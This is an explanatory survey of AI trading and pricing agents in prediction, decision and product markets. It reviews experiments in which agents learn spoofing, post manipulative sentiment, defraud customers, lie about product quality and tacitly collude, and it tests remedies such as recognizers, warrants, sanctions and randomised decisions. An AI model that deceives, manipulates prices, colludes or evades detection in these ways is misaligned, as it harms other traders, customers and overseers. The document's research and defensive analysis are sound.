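An agent can distort a market's price without having most of the money if it can persuade other traders to spend theirs. Suppose the migration has a 50 per cent chance of finishing by Friday, and the price (again with b = 100) is 0.50. A manipulator buys 40.55 "yes" shares for $22.31, which raises the price to 0.60, and then posts a false report that the network tests went well. The other traders believe it and buy until the price reaches 0.80. The manipulator then sells its shares for $31.02, making about $8.70 whether or not the migration finishes on time. The traders it misled paid $69.31 for shares worth $49.04 on average.

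If the other traders realize the report is misleading and sell until the price is back at 0.50 before the manipulator closes its position, the manipulator loses $4.08. The scheme therefore has to work about one time in three to break even.

Traders call this "pump and dump". Spoofing has the same effect through the order book. A spoofer posts offers to buy that it intends to cancel, then sells once others have raised their bids in response. This is impossible in an LMSR, which has no standing offers. On an order book, spoofing distorts the signal that stayed informative in the experiment by Deck and colleagues.

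Traders can remove the profit from false reports by allowing for how often such reports are false. Suppose good and bad test results are equally likely, and that good results imply an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time and bad results a 20 per cent chance. Half the agents that might post are manipulators that always claim good results, and the rest are honest. A claim of good results is then true two times out of three and implies a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time. The price stops at 0.60, and the manipulator sells its shares for what it paid. But an honest agent's report of good results also moves the price only to 0.60, when 0.80 would be right.

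Experiments on deceptive agents differ in where the deception comes from. In instructed deception, the experimenter tells an agent to mislead others, which helps show how much harm an attacker could do. In learned deception, an agent rewarded for profit during training learns to mislead others because doing so is profitable. In spontaneous deception, an agent misleads others without being told to or trained for profit in that market. Learned and spontaneous deception matter most to honest operators, because their agents might manipulate a market without anyone intending it.

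### Spoofing as a learned strategy

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models the temptation to spoof as a small grid. Each square represents a portfolio, and the trader moves between squares by buying and selling two contracts until it reaches the most valuable portfolio. Poor liquidity in one contract blocks a square. A spoofer can shift this obstacle instead of going around it, so from one starting square it needs two moves, while an honest trader needs four.

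When honest and manipulative moves cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most squares. Raising the cost of manipulative moves to as much as 4.53 units, compared with 1 for an ordinary trade, left only honest moves optimal. Spoofing persisted even when it shifted the obstacle only one time in ten.

The model shows why a trader might spoof, but it provides little evidence about what learning agents would discover. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues listed the manipulative moves in advance, chose a grid on which those moves could be profitable, and computed the best strategy from a complete description of the market. They also assumed that every manipulative move is fined. If regulators caught only one in ten, the fine would have to be roughly ten times as large to deter a risk-neutral trader.

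In *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), an agent learned a strategy by trial and error in a simulated stock market. The other traders were 1,000 that relied on private valuations and 10 fast traders that predicted short-term price moves from the order book. The agent could buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the market price, sell, cancel its orders, refresh them or do nothing. These actions are all ordinary, and only certain sequences of them amount to spoofing. The agent's reward was its profit minus a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange.

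Byrd had written a spoofing program by hand and used its trades to train a recognizer. This neural network scores any sequence of 20 actions from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles spoofing. One version of the learning agent multiplied the reward from each profitable sale by 1 minus this score, so a $100 gain with a score of 0.9 counted as $10. Another version left the reward unchanged but made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise the spoofing score.

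| Learning agent | Average daily profit | Average spoofing score | Average result for fast order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could only buy immediately, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| All actions, rewarded for profit | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| All actions, reward reduced by the score | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| All actions, high-scoring choices less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

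The agent with all actions and no recognizer learned to spoof without instruction or examples. It also had rare but very large losses, and Byrd suspects these happened when other traders accepted offers it had meant to cancel. Both versions with the recognizer avoided these losses and still made a good profit.

Byrd concludes that these two versions learned to profit without spoofing. The evidence that they traded lawfully is their low score, but the last column of the table gives some reason for doubt. They earned about 50 times as much as the agent that couldn't place standing orders, and the fast traders also lost nearly 50 times as much. The agents may have found a legitimate way to profit from standing orders, or a form of manipulation that the recognizer had not learned to detect. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only the behaviour it recognizes.

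US law may not cover an agent that learns to spoof on its own. It defines spoofing as placing orders with the intent to cancel them, and Byrd notes that the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading. An operator who told an agent only to make money might therefore not have broken the law, although other traders would lose just as much as they would from intentional spoofing.

### A trader that controls a language model

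*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) extended the idea from orders to messages. A learning agent traded eight company stocks and one fund in a simulation that replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders. It repeatedly chose how many shares to trade and how positive a social media post should sound, and a small Llama model then wrote the post in that tone. A second trader sampled the feed about once a minute, used a program to classify the tone of the posts, and traded in the direction of the prevailing tone. The learning agent's only goal was to maximise its reward, and it was not told what its choices meant.

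When the agent could post, its average daily profit rose by about 50 per cent, from $533 to $803, with gains in seven of the nine securities. The target's average loss grew by 14 per cent. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to influence prices.

The dollar amounts make this less certain. The target lost only about $2.45 more per day, less than 1 per cent of the agent's extra $270. The rest could have come from other orders in the market, or partly from chance. Profits varied so widely that, if the 180 trials of each kind were independent, the standard error of the $270 difference would be about $200. Byrd also tested the agent on the same hour of data it had trained on, and the target could not learn to ignore misleading posts.

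This design shows why relying on a language model's honesty may not prevent manipulation. The Llama model received recent orders and a sentiment to express, but no information about the trader's holdings or plans, so it could not tell whether a cheerful post would serve a trader who was about to sell. Even a model trained to refuse to help with manipulation might write such a post, because the deceptive strategy is in the program that chooses the sentiment.

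Language models can also learn to deceive through training. *Toolflation* (2026), a study of how seller agents describe their tools, cites work by El and Zou (2025) in which models became more deceptive after being trained to win sales or votes.

### Fraud without instructions to deceive

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a market for expert services, such as car repair, where the seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs. An agent in the migration market that pays another agent to interpret the test logs would have the same problem.

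Four GPT-5.1 experts competed for four GPT-5.1 consumers. Each consumer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and fixed either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and fixed only small problems. The expert learned which problem the consumer had and could undertreat (give the cheap treatment for a big problem) or overcharge (charge the high price for the cheap treatment). Erlei and Meub gave some experts no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the total payoff. The table covers 16-round markets in which consumers could neither identify individual experts nor check which treatment they received. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Dulleck and colleagues.

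| Experts | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6.4% | 7.1% |

The experts given no objective provide the clearest evidence of spontaneous deception, but their instructions were not entirely neutral. Erlei and Meub told every agent to find a strategy for the game and plan ahead, and reminded the experts that they had no legal obligation to solve the problem. The model may have inferred that it should maximise its own payoff. One sentence about fairness nearly eliminated fraud, which suggests that operators have considerable control over this behaviour, at least when they want honest agents.

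Consumers did little to discipline the experts. They mostly looked for low prices and kept returning to experts who had cheated them. Letting them recognise individual experts raised their total income over the 16 rounds from $103 to $184 when experts had no objective, but lowered it from $160 to $55 when experts maximised their own payoff. That was less than the $102 consumers could have earned by staying out of the market. Letting consumers see which treatment they had received reduced undertreatment among humans to 53 per cent, but experts with no objective still undertreated every big problem.

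Galanis's agents also lied about their private facts without being instructed to. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews other cases and finds that agents tend to behave worse once honesty conflicts with their payoff. It argues that marketplace operators should change the payoffs, since they control the platform's rules but usually not the models.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a change with GPT-4o buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Nobody told the sellers to lie. When buyers had only ratings to protect them, an average of 45.8 sales per run, about 13 per cent of the total, were counterfeit.

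The researchers then let sellers back their claims with a deposit, called a warrant. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a claim, and a seller caught misrepresenting a low-quality product lost $8. Lying about a warranted product earned $6 if unchallenged, compared with $4 for honesty, so lying became less profitable than honesty once buyers challenged more than one false claim in four. Counterfeit sales fell to 14.0 per run, and both buyers and sellers were better off.

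The warrants reduced counterfeit sales less when the researchers gave sellers messages about a price war, with 8.0 counterfeit sales per run with warrants and 9.8 without. Sellers could communicate in that test, and even without warrants they sold far fewer counterfeits than in the main comparison, so the amount of deception evidently depends heavily on the setting. Each condition also had only five runs.

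A forecasting market could use a similar deposit. An agent that reported good test results would put up money and lose it if the logs later contradicted the report. This works for claims that somebody can eventually check, but not for vague claims about what another trader is thinking.

### Adversaries instructed to mislead

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) measured the harm done by agents instructed to deceive. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered three goods over 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one of the goods. Producing a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either other good raised it by 3. An agent could also take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. To prevent this, the two partners could trade through a neutral program that guaranteed delivery.

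Ng and Shen added hostile agents in stages until they made up 16 of the 34 agents. In one run, the hostile agents were simple programs that always cheated, and honest agents accumulated an average utility of 1,556. In other runs, they were language models instructed to undermine the market, and the researchers revised those instructions over six versions. Under the most harmful version, honest agents averaged 1,350, which was 13.3 per cent less than in the run with simple programs.

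Honest agents had largely dismissed earlier, cruder falsehoods because they could check them against a public record of trades. The most harmful version combined true statements about past trades with claims about the traders' motives, which the agents could not check against any record. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The hostile agents also made hundreds of attractive offers that they would cheat on, so the messages may account for only part of the damage. Honest agents still gained from the market in every round, because those that found a reliable partner could use the neutral program to trade safely.

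The 13.3 per cent figure comes from a single run and compares deceptive agents with simple cheats, not with a market free of hostile agents. The first version of the language-model adversary raised honest agents' utility by 14 per cent, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trading it brought. If that increase was partly due to chance, ordinary variation between runs could be as large as the reported harm.

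### Capability of deceivers and targets

A more capable target could check more claims and reason better about why a stranger would share good news, but a more capable deceiver could find claims that are harder to check. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to pair weak and strong deceivers with weak and strong targets. Ng and Shen, Lei and colleagues, and Erlei and Meub each used the same model on both sides, and the target in Byrd's social media experiment followed a fixed rule.

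The closest evidence on deceivers comes from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which scored the honesty of five models as they bargained, with lower scores meaning less honesty. When a model had information that the other side lacked, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.04 as a seller and 1.01 as a buyer, while a much smaller 9-billion-parameter model scored 1.25 and 1.23. GPT-5.5 scored 1.13 and 1.26, so the most capable models were not uniformly less honest. The scores don't measure how persuasive the models were.

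Willingness to deceive may depend as much on the particular model as on its capability. *Toolflation* cites a 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models had an incentive to lie but were not told to. Some deceived the customers they were serving, while others almost never did. Ng and Shen cite a related 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which models contributed money to a shared pool. Traditional models sustained contribution rates of 69 to 94 per cent, compared with 27 to 63 per cent for models trained to reason at length. This suggests that better reasoning can make an agent more likely to exploit others, although keeping money back is not deception.

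An adversary's strategy can also affect how much harm it does when its capability stays the same. Ng and Shen used DeepSeek-V3 for every adversary, yet the harm varied widely between versions of the adversaries' instructions. If that variation was not mostly chance, a more capable agent might find the more harmful strategies without people revising its instructions.

Traders who are skilled at reading signals can be easier to mislead. The fast traders in Byrd's spoofing experiment lost money because they studied the order book. The two groups of traders that ignored it did far better with the agent that learned to spoof than with the one that couldn't. One group averaged $3,413 a day instead of −$32, and the other averaged $10,510 instead of $59. Byrd attributes this to the fast traders having previously profited at those groups' expense. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, false commentary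 misled the model with the highest benchmark scores most often.

Greater capability could still help targets recognise unreliable signals, but a public log of the test results would let even a weak agent check the claim.

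## Collusion among AI agents

Checking claims against a public log does not stop agents from choosing not to compete. Suppose the company needs a server migration every week and invites two contractor agents to bid. Each migration costs a contractor $1,000, the company will pay at most $2,000, and the lower bid wins. Competition should drive the bids down to about $1,000. But if both agents keep bidding $2,000 and a coin toss decides who gets the job, each makes an average profit of $500 a week. Neither has lied, and they may never have exchanged a message. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices or profits above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

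### Why patience can sustain high prices

A contractor that bids $1,999 wins this week's job for certain and makes $999. It might be deterred by the threat that its rival will bid $1,000 from then on, which would leave no profit for either of them. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar of profit earned next week.

Suppose n identical sellers share a monopoly profit of M per period. A seller that keeps colluding expects M/n each period, which is worth M/[n(1 − δ)] in total. A seller that undercuts makes almost M once and then nothing. Colluding is at least as good if

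M/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ M, so that δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain collusion, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Agents can easily meet this condition if they set prices frequently. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, a day's delay reduces the value of a profit by less than 0.03 per cent, so the discount factor for daily pricing is above 0.999.

The condition assumes that rivals always notice a price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general threshold. For the two contractors, it is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the probability that a rival notices a cut. If a rival notices only one cut in ten, the contractors need a discount factor of at least 0.91. Collusion could last if the threshold is met, but the agents may still never start colluding.

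Researchers often measure the outcome with a profit index:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit index is 0 under competition and 1 when the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. Contractors that make $300 a week each have an index of 0.6. Many experiments use the same simulated market, in which two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 to supply. Some buyers stay with the more expensive seller, so the competitive price is $1.47 instead of $1. The sellers' joint profit is highest when both charge $1.92. A price index works the same way but can mislead, because it keeps rising when sellers charge more than $1.92, even though they lose so many buyers that their profits fall.

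### From simple learning programs to language models

The standard early evidence of collusion comes from Calvano and colleagues (2020), who used Q-learning programs, which record how profitable each price has been in each situation and gradually favour the best. These programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, but often needed long training, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026).

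Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer replaced the Q-learners with GPT-4, which needed no training in the market. According to Garra, each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods. Agents told not to undermine profitability charged much more than agents reminded that lower prices usually sell more.

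Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the first wording and 29 per cent with the second. The results were less extreme than with GPT-4, as only about 5 per cent of runs with the first wording exceeded the monopoly price.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) extended the Q-learning work from sellers to traders. In a Kyle-style market, two traders who both know an asset's value can earn more by trading less, because heavy trading moves the price towards that value and reduces their profit on every share. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, report that if the market maker's pricing rule is fixed, each cartel member would trade 25 per cent less than a competing trader and earn 12.5 per cent more. Those figures imply that the price would on average move only halfway to the asset's value, instead of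 two-thirds of the way. Collusion between informed traders therefore makes prices less accurate and costs other people money.

### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

High prices alone do not show that a threat of retaliation is keeping them high. Agents may also charge too much because they misread the market or learned a fixed rule in training. Tran and Yu distinguish these cases by forcing an agent to cheat.

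Suppose both sellers charge $1.81. The researchers copy the running market, including the agents' histories and future random draws, and force one seller in the copy to charge $1.63 for one period. If its rival then charges $1.81 in the original and $1.63 in the copy, the rival has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1. A seller that only maximises its current profit would still match roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment. The researchers also compare the cheating seller's profits in the two markets over the next few periods, because cheating should be unprofitable in an enforced cartel.

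When one price-setting Q-learner was forced to cut its price, the others punished it with cuts 1.3 times as large, and it lost money. Q-learners that traded an asset also seemed to collude, closing 86 per cent of the gap between competitive and cartel trading. But when the researchers forced one of them to trade more aggressively, its rival did not react, and the deviating trader earned more by doing so. Noise had made some aggressive orders look bad during training, so the learners had abandoned them. Dou and colleagues had already identified this bias, as well as punishment in markets with little noise.

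In the clearest demonstration, Tran and Yu trained two groups of pricing agents from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Agents in the first group trained against a rival that copied their last price, and they learned to keep prices high. Agents in the second group trained against a rival that often undercut them, and they learned to match its cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each agent with a copy of itself.

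| Training rival | Price | Profit, relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Cheating seller's gain, in periods of competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the last price | About twice cost | 1.50 times | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Often undercut | About twice cost | 1.49 times | 1.00 | −0.18 |

An observer could not tell the two pairs of agents apart from their prices and profits alone, but only the agents trained against an undercutting rival enforced the high price. This enforcement was fragile, since it appeared in four of nine training runs and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

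Among nine language models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a forced price cut, by matching it almost exactly. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Several of the other models appeared to follow fixed habits. Multiplying all prices and costs by ten should make no difference to a strategy, but it changed the price index in six of seven tests. These tests covered six open-weight models, one of them both with and without reasoning. The models without special training that traded an asset had no cartel to enforce, because they earned competitive profits or less.

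These results cast doubt on some earlier evidence that agents punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, as punishment would predict. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model instructed to consider only the current period, which gave it no reason to punish a rival. Fish and colleagues had also inserted worries about price wars into agents' notes and seen prices rise. This shows that the worries affected prices, but not that a rival would have started a price war. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, and some open-weight models mentioned them without ever retaliating.

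A test that cuts the price for only one period can miss agents that punish only repeated cheating. It also requires a market that researchers can copy. But knowing whether anyone enforces a high price helps predict how a new competitor would affect it. A newcomer can profitably undercut agents that charge high prices out of habit, but may be discouraged from entering if agents match every price cut.

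### How differences between agents affect prices

Keppo and colleagues' experiments used the same standard market. They told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents to use 0, which means considering only the current period. In the pairs with unequal data, only one agent could see its rival's past prices. The researchers ran each pairing ten times with a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and five times with GPT-5-mini. The profit indices below follow from the average prices and the market's demand formula, assuming both agents charged the same price.

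| Pair | DeepSeek price | Profit index | GPT-5-mini price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 (+22%) | 0.91 | $2.31 (+57%) | 0.14 |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 (+10%) | 0.49 | $2.00 (+36%) | 0.96 |
| Unequal data | $1.58 (+7%) | 0.36 | $2.09 (+42%) | 0.83 |
| Two myopic agents | $1.47 (0%) | 0.00 | $1.05 (−29%) | −1.75 |

With the DeepSeek model, differences between the agents in patience or data reduced both prices and profits. With GPT-5-mini, such differences also reduced prices but would have raised the agents' joint profit, although Keppo and colleagues report the same pattern as for DeepSeek. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents had priced so far above the monopoly level that they would have earned little more than they would under competition, and the differences brought prices closer to that level.

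The threat of punishment cannot explain all of these results either. It has no effect on a myopic agent, yet prices stayed 10 per cent above the competitive level when a patient DeepSeek agent faced a myopic one. The experiment stopped once the two agents' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, so it does not show how long those prices would have lasted.

Adding sellers made agreement harder. Three patient DeepSeek agents settled at $2.00, four took much longer to settle and reached $1.63, and five did not settle within 1,000 periods. With five sellers, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31, so the agents were still charging about 15 per cent more than the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues reported a gap of only 3 per cent because they used the competitive price for two sellers.

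The information agents see may affect prices more than the model they run on. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash in a market where the cheapest seller gets every buyer. When agents saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and set a new price each period, prices stayed high and buyers kept 15 per cent of the available gains. When agents saw a summary of their own results and chose a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods, prices fell close to cost and buyers kept 95 per cent.

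The researchers then changed these features one at a time in the standard market. Asking for a range of prices instead of a single price made little difference, but hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the price index. This is consistent with the DeepSeek results on unequal data and with the role of ρ in the patience condition.

### Whether capability itself raises collusion

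GPT-5-mini's higher prices are weak evidence that capability promotes collusion, because the two models differ in much more than capability. GPT-5-mini also seems to have set extreme prices in both directions. Its myopic agents charged barely more than cost, which is less than a seller that cared only about current profit would have charged.

Keppo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of capability by pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version. Both were patient and had the same data. Their price settled at 21 per cent above the competitive level, almost the same as for two large models, but took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. In a representative run, the larger model kept its price steady and the smaller one gradually followed. The experiment did not pair two small models, so it can't show whether making both agents more capable would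 raise prices.

Other comparisons give mixed results. GPT-5.2 was the only prompted model to punish in Tran and Yu's audit, yet a very small model learned to do so with suitable training. Bichler and colleagues tested a simple learning rule that favours prices that have either done well or had few trials, and it kept prices near the ceiling when it played against itself. Gemini agents that played against several simple learners earned more than 70 per cent of the profit, mostly by undercutting them. A capable agent can bring down high prices that depend on its rivals' habits, but it might also learn to enforce a cartel with a rival that thinks ahead.

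Operators can also make collusion more stable without changing the model. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) used a language model to revise the instructions of two pricing agents after each round of simulated markets. The revisions were meant to improve the agents' strategy and could not be used to pass secrets. After three rounds, each agent's profit was closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03), and prices were more stable, including in markets that had not been used to revise the instructions. Total profit did not change significantly.

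The agents' revised instructions were to keep stable discounts relative to each other and avoid ties. Both agents received the same text, which probably made coordination easier than it would be for rival firms that each improve their own instructions.

A proper test of capability would pair models of the same size, some small and some large, all from the same family and with the same patience, data and instructions. It would then force price cuts and check whether larger models punish them more. Without such a test, it remains unclear whether capability raises collusion on its own.

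### Collusion between forecasters

Forecasters can also collude against a sponsor that pays each of them separately. Suppose the sponsor reduces each agent's pay by its Brier score, the squared gap between its forecast and the outcome. One agent believes the migration has a 0.5 chance of finishing on time, and another believes the chance is 0.9.

| Reports | Joint loss if on time | Joint loss if late |
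|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 | 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

If both agents report 0.7, they reduce their joint loss by 0.08 whatever the outcome. In general, the reduction is half the squared difference between their beliefs.

The two agents need a side payment to share the gain from colluding, because each expects, given its own belief, to lose 0.04 by changing its report. They could agree that the agent with the lower estimate will pay the other 0.12 if the migration is on time and receive 0.28 from the other if it is late. Each agent ends up 0.04 better off in both cases. The sponsor pays more and sees two agents who seem to agree, although they disagree sharply.

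Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, the same agents would do best by both reporting 0.75. This would raise their joint pay by $22.31 whatever the outcome, and would also raise the average report from 0.70 to 0.75.

Repeated dealings can sustain high prices more easily than they can replace the side payment. Each contractor prefers a shared high price to competition, so the threat of competition can deter it from undercutting that price. A forecaster that receives no side payment expects to do better by going back to honest forecasts. Agents with different owners would therefore need a contract they could rely on, but an operator that owns both agents wouldn't need one because it collects both payments.

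A sequential market scoring rule such as the LMSR removes the guaranteed gain, because the pair's joint pay depends only on the prices before and after they trade. If they move the price from 0.50 to 0.90, they gain $58.78 if the migration is on time and lose $160.94 if it is late. If they move it to 0.70, they gain $33.65 or lose $51.08. Neither price is better in both cases, so the pair does best by moving the price to the probability it believes after pooling its information. The sponsor's maximum loss stays at $69.31 however many accounts trade.

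The LMSR also weakens the incentive to trade less found in a Kyle-style market, where every order is filled at the same price, so buying more raises the price a trader pays for all its shares. An LMSR charges separately for each small price step, so a trader with no later chance to trade gains from each step until the price reaches its own belief, even if it has no competitor.

Colluding agents can still profit at outsiders' expense. One can push the price in the wrong direction, and its partner can trade against the outsiders who follow. If nobody else has their information, they can also hold it back until just before the market closes. The final price is then accurate but comes too late for the managers to use. These possibilities follow from the payment rules. The language-model experiments described above tested sellers and traders, not paid forecasters.

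### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling agents not to collude has produced very different results. When Keppo and colleagues gave two patient GPT-5-mini agents this instruction, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. But at that price each agent would earn only about a tenth of its competitive profit, so a firm would have good reason to remove the instruction. Regulators might struggle to check whether it had.

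Garra instead warned DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that someone was monitoring the market, and compared the warning with two stronger measures. The table covers runs with the wording that had produced the highest prices.

| Measure | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning | 0.24 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 |

The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. Agents saw their reduced profits but not the formula, yet their prices fell almost to the competitive level. A real regulator would find these damages harder to calculate, because the formula uses the competitive and monopoly prices, which the experimenter could calculate from the simulated market. The third seller had the largest effect, measured against a separate competitive benchmark for the three-seller market, but it also took customers from the other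 two. Each measure had only seven runs.

Published rules with sanctions have also reduced collusion more than a written ban. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of firms that chose how much of several goods to supply and could collude by dividing the goods between them. A public file set out the sanctions and how a firm could regain good standing, and a separate program applied them when market outcomes suggested coordination. Severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent, with 90 runs in each condition, whereas a written ban without sanctions did not reliably reduce it. Because collusion was also measured from market outcomes, the agents may partly have learned to avoid the patterns that triggered sanctions. Forcing one firm to deviate could show whether its rival still punished it.

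Mixing different agents is a less dependable way to lower prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learner, prices never settled and ended 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. But mixing model sizes hardly lowered prices, and Bichler and colleagues saw high prices persist in several mixed markets. In one run, an agent kept its price at the ceiling, while its rival slightly undercut it about a third of the time and took 66 per cent of the profit. These were single runs, so they show only that high prices can persist when agents differ.

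Hiding rivals' prices may reduce collusion in markets for goods, but a prediction market can't hide its price without preventing traders from learning from each other. It could hide who made each trade, which would make it harder for colluding agents to identify and punish one that broke their agreement. But other traders would then find it harder to tell whether a large order came from someone with good information or from a manipulator.

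## Steering a decision market

In an ordinary prediction market, a trader who pushes a price to a false level loses money at settlement. In a decision market, where prices determine which action is taken, that loss is smaller. A trader with no outside stake in the outcome can then profit by getting the worse action chosen.

### The profit in sinking the better plan

Suppose the company must choose between two migration plans, A and B. For each plan, it runs an LMSR market with b = 100 on whether the plan would finish by Friday. It adopts the plan with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Plan A trades at 0.70 and plan B at 0.20. One agent knows the true chances are 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B.

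If the agent corrects both prices, the company adopts A, and only the bets on A count. The agent expects to earn

b [0.8 log(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3)] ≈ 0.026b,

or $2.57. It earns nothing for correcting B, whose price was off by 40 points.

The agent could instead raise B to 0.60 and push A just below 0.60. The company then adopts B, and the agent expects to earn

b [0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8)] ≈ 0.382b,

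or $38.19. The chance of finishing on time has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent. The false price for A cost the agent nothing, because the company refunded those bets. Anyone who later checks the agent's settled forecasts will find them accurate, since 0.60 was the right price for B.

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives a simpler example. A manager is about to hire one of two developers, and the markets put their chances of finishing a project on time at 60 and 80 per cent. An expert who believes the figures should be 70 and 80 can profit only if the manager hires the first developer. The expert therefore has a reason to pretend the second is incompetent. In general, a trader gains most when the decision maker chooses the action whose price was most wrong, however bad that action is.

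Other traders can limit the damage. If plan A's price is 0.59, a second agent that knows the truth can raise it to 0.80 and expect to earn $10.00. Plan A then wins, and the manipulator loses an expected $7.43 on bets it had hoped to get back. But manipulation still pays more than honesty unless the chance of such a correction exceeds about 78 per cent, so a manipulator has good reason to trade just before the market closes.

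### Leaving the choice partly to chance

In Chen and colleagues' solution, the company draws the plan at random, using odds that may favour the plan with the higher price but never rule out the other. It then divides every payment by the probability of the plan it drew. If plan A has probability d, the agent's expected payment from A's market is d × (score/d), and d cancels. The agent expects to earn the same as if both markets were certain to settle, so it gains nothing by changing the odds.

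The table compares the two rules when the agent raises B to 0.60 and moves A to various prices.

| Price of A after the trade | Expected profit if the higher price wins | Expected profit with a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (honest) | $2.57 | $40.76 |
| 0.75 | $1.87 | $40.06 |
| 0.61 | −$5.76 | $32.43 |
| 0.59 | $38.19 | $30.76 |
| 0.50 | $38.19 | $21.49 |

With the random draw, a trader earns about 0.408b by reporting honestly and about 0.215b by pushing A to 0.50. Like the honesty result for an ordinary LMSR, this result applies to traders who are indifferent to risk and trade only once.

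Chen and colleagues also proved that no payment rule can make honesty strictly the best strategy unless every action has some chance of being chosen. If the company will never adopt plan B, nobody can test a forecast about it, so two agents with different beliefs about B must receive the same pay.

Keeping the agents honest this way means the company sometimes adopts the worse plan. If B has a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, the average chance of finishing on time falls from 80 to 79 per cent. Payments in B's market also become rare but large. An agent that raises B's estimate from 0.20 to 0.60 usually receives nothing from that market, but if the company draws B, the agent gains $2,197 if the migration finishes on time and owes $1,386 if it doesn't.

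A sponsor can use its budget to work out the smallest chance it can give B. The most it could owe for that correction of B, before dividing by the chance, is $109.86. If its budget is $1,000, it must give B a chance of at least 11 per cent. A 1 per cent chance would require $10,986, and the sponsor's possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

The managers must also obey the draw. If it picks B when the prices show that A is better, they will be tempted to adopt A anyway. Traders who expect this will disregard the draw and go back to manipulating. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who promises to hire the slower developer is "simply not credible".

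Randomising is easier to accept when a sponsor makes many similar decisions and each mistake does little harm. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a forecasting project within a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to assess about 3,000 social science papers. Other teams could repeat only about 250 of the studies. The design includes a decision market in which forecasts influence which studies get repeated, with a random element to keep forecasters honest. Repeating a less useful study wastes some money but does little other harm. However, with about one paper in twelve selected, payments would have to be about twelve times as large on average. Trading was also thin, with 1,729 trades on 300 claims in the first round of the project's ordinary markets.

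### Alternatives to the lottery

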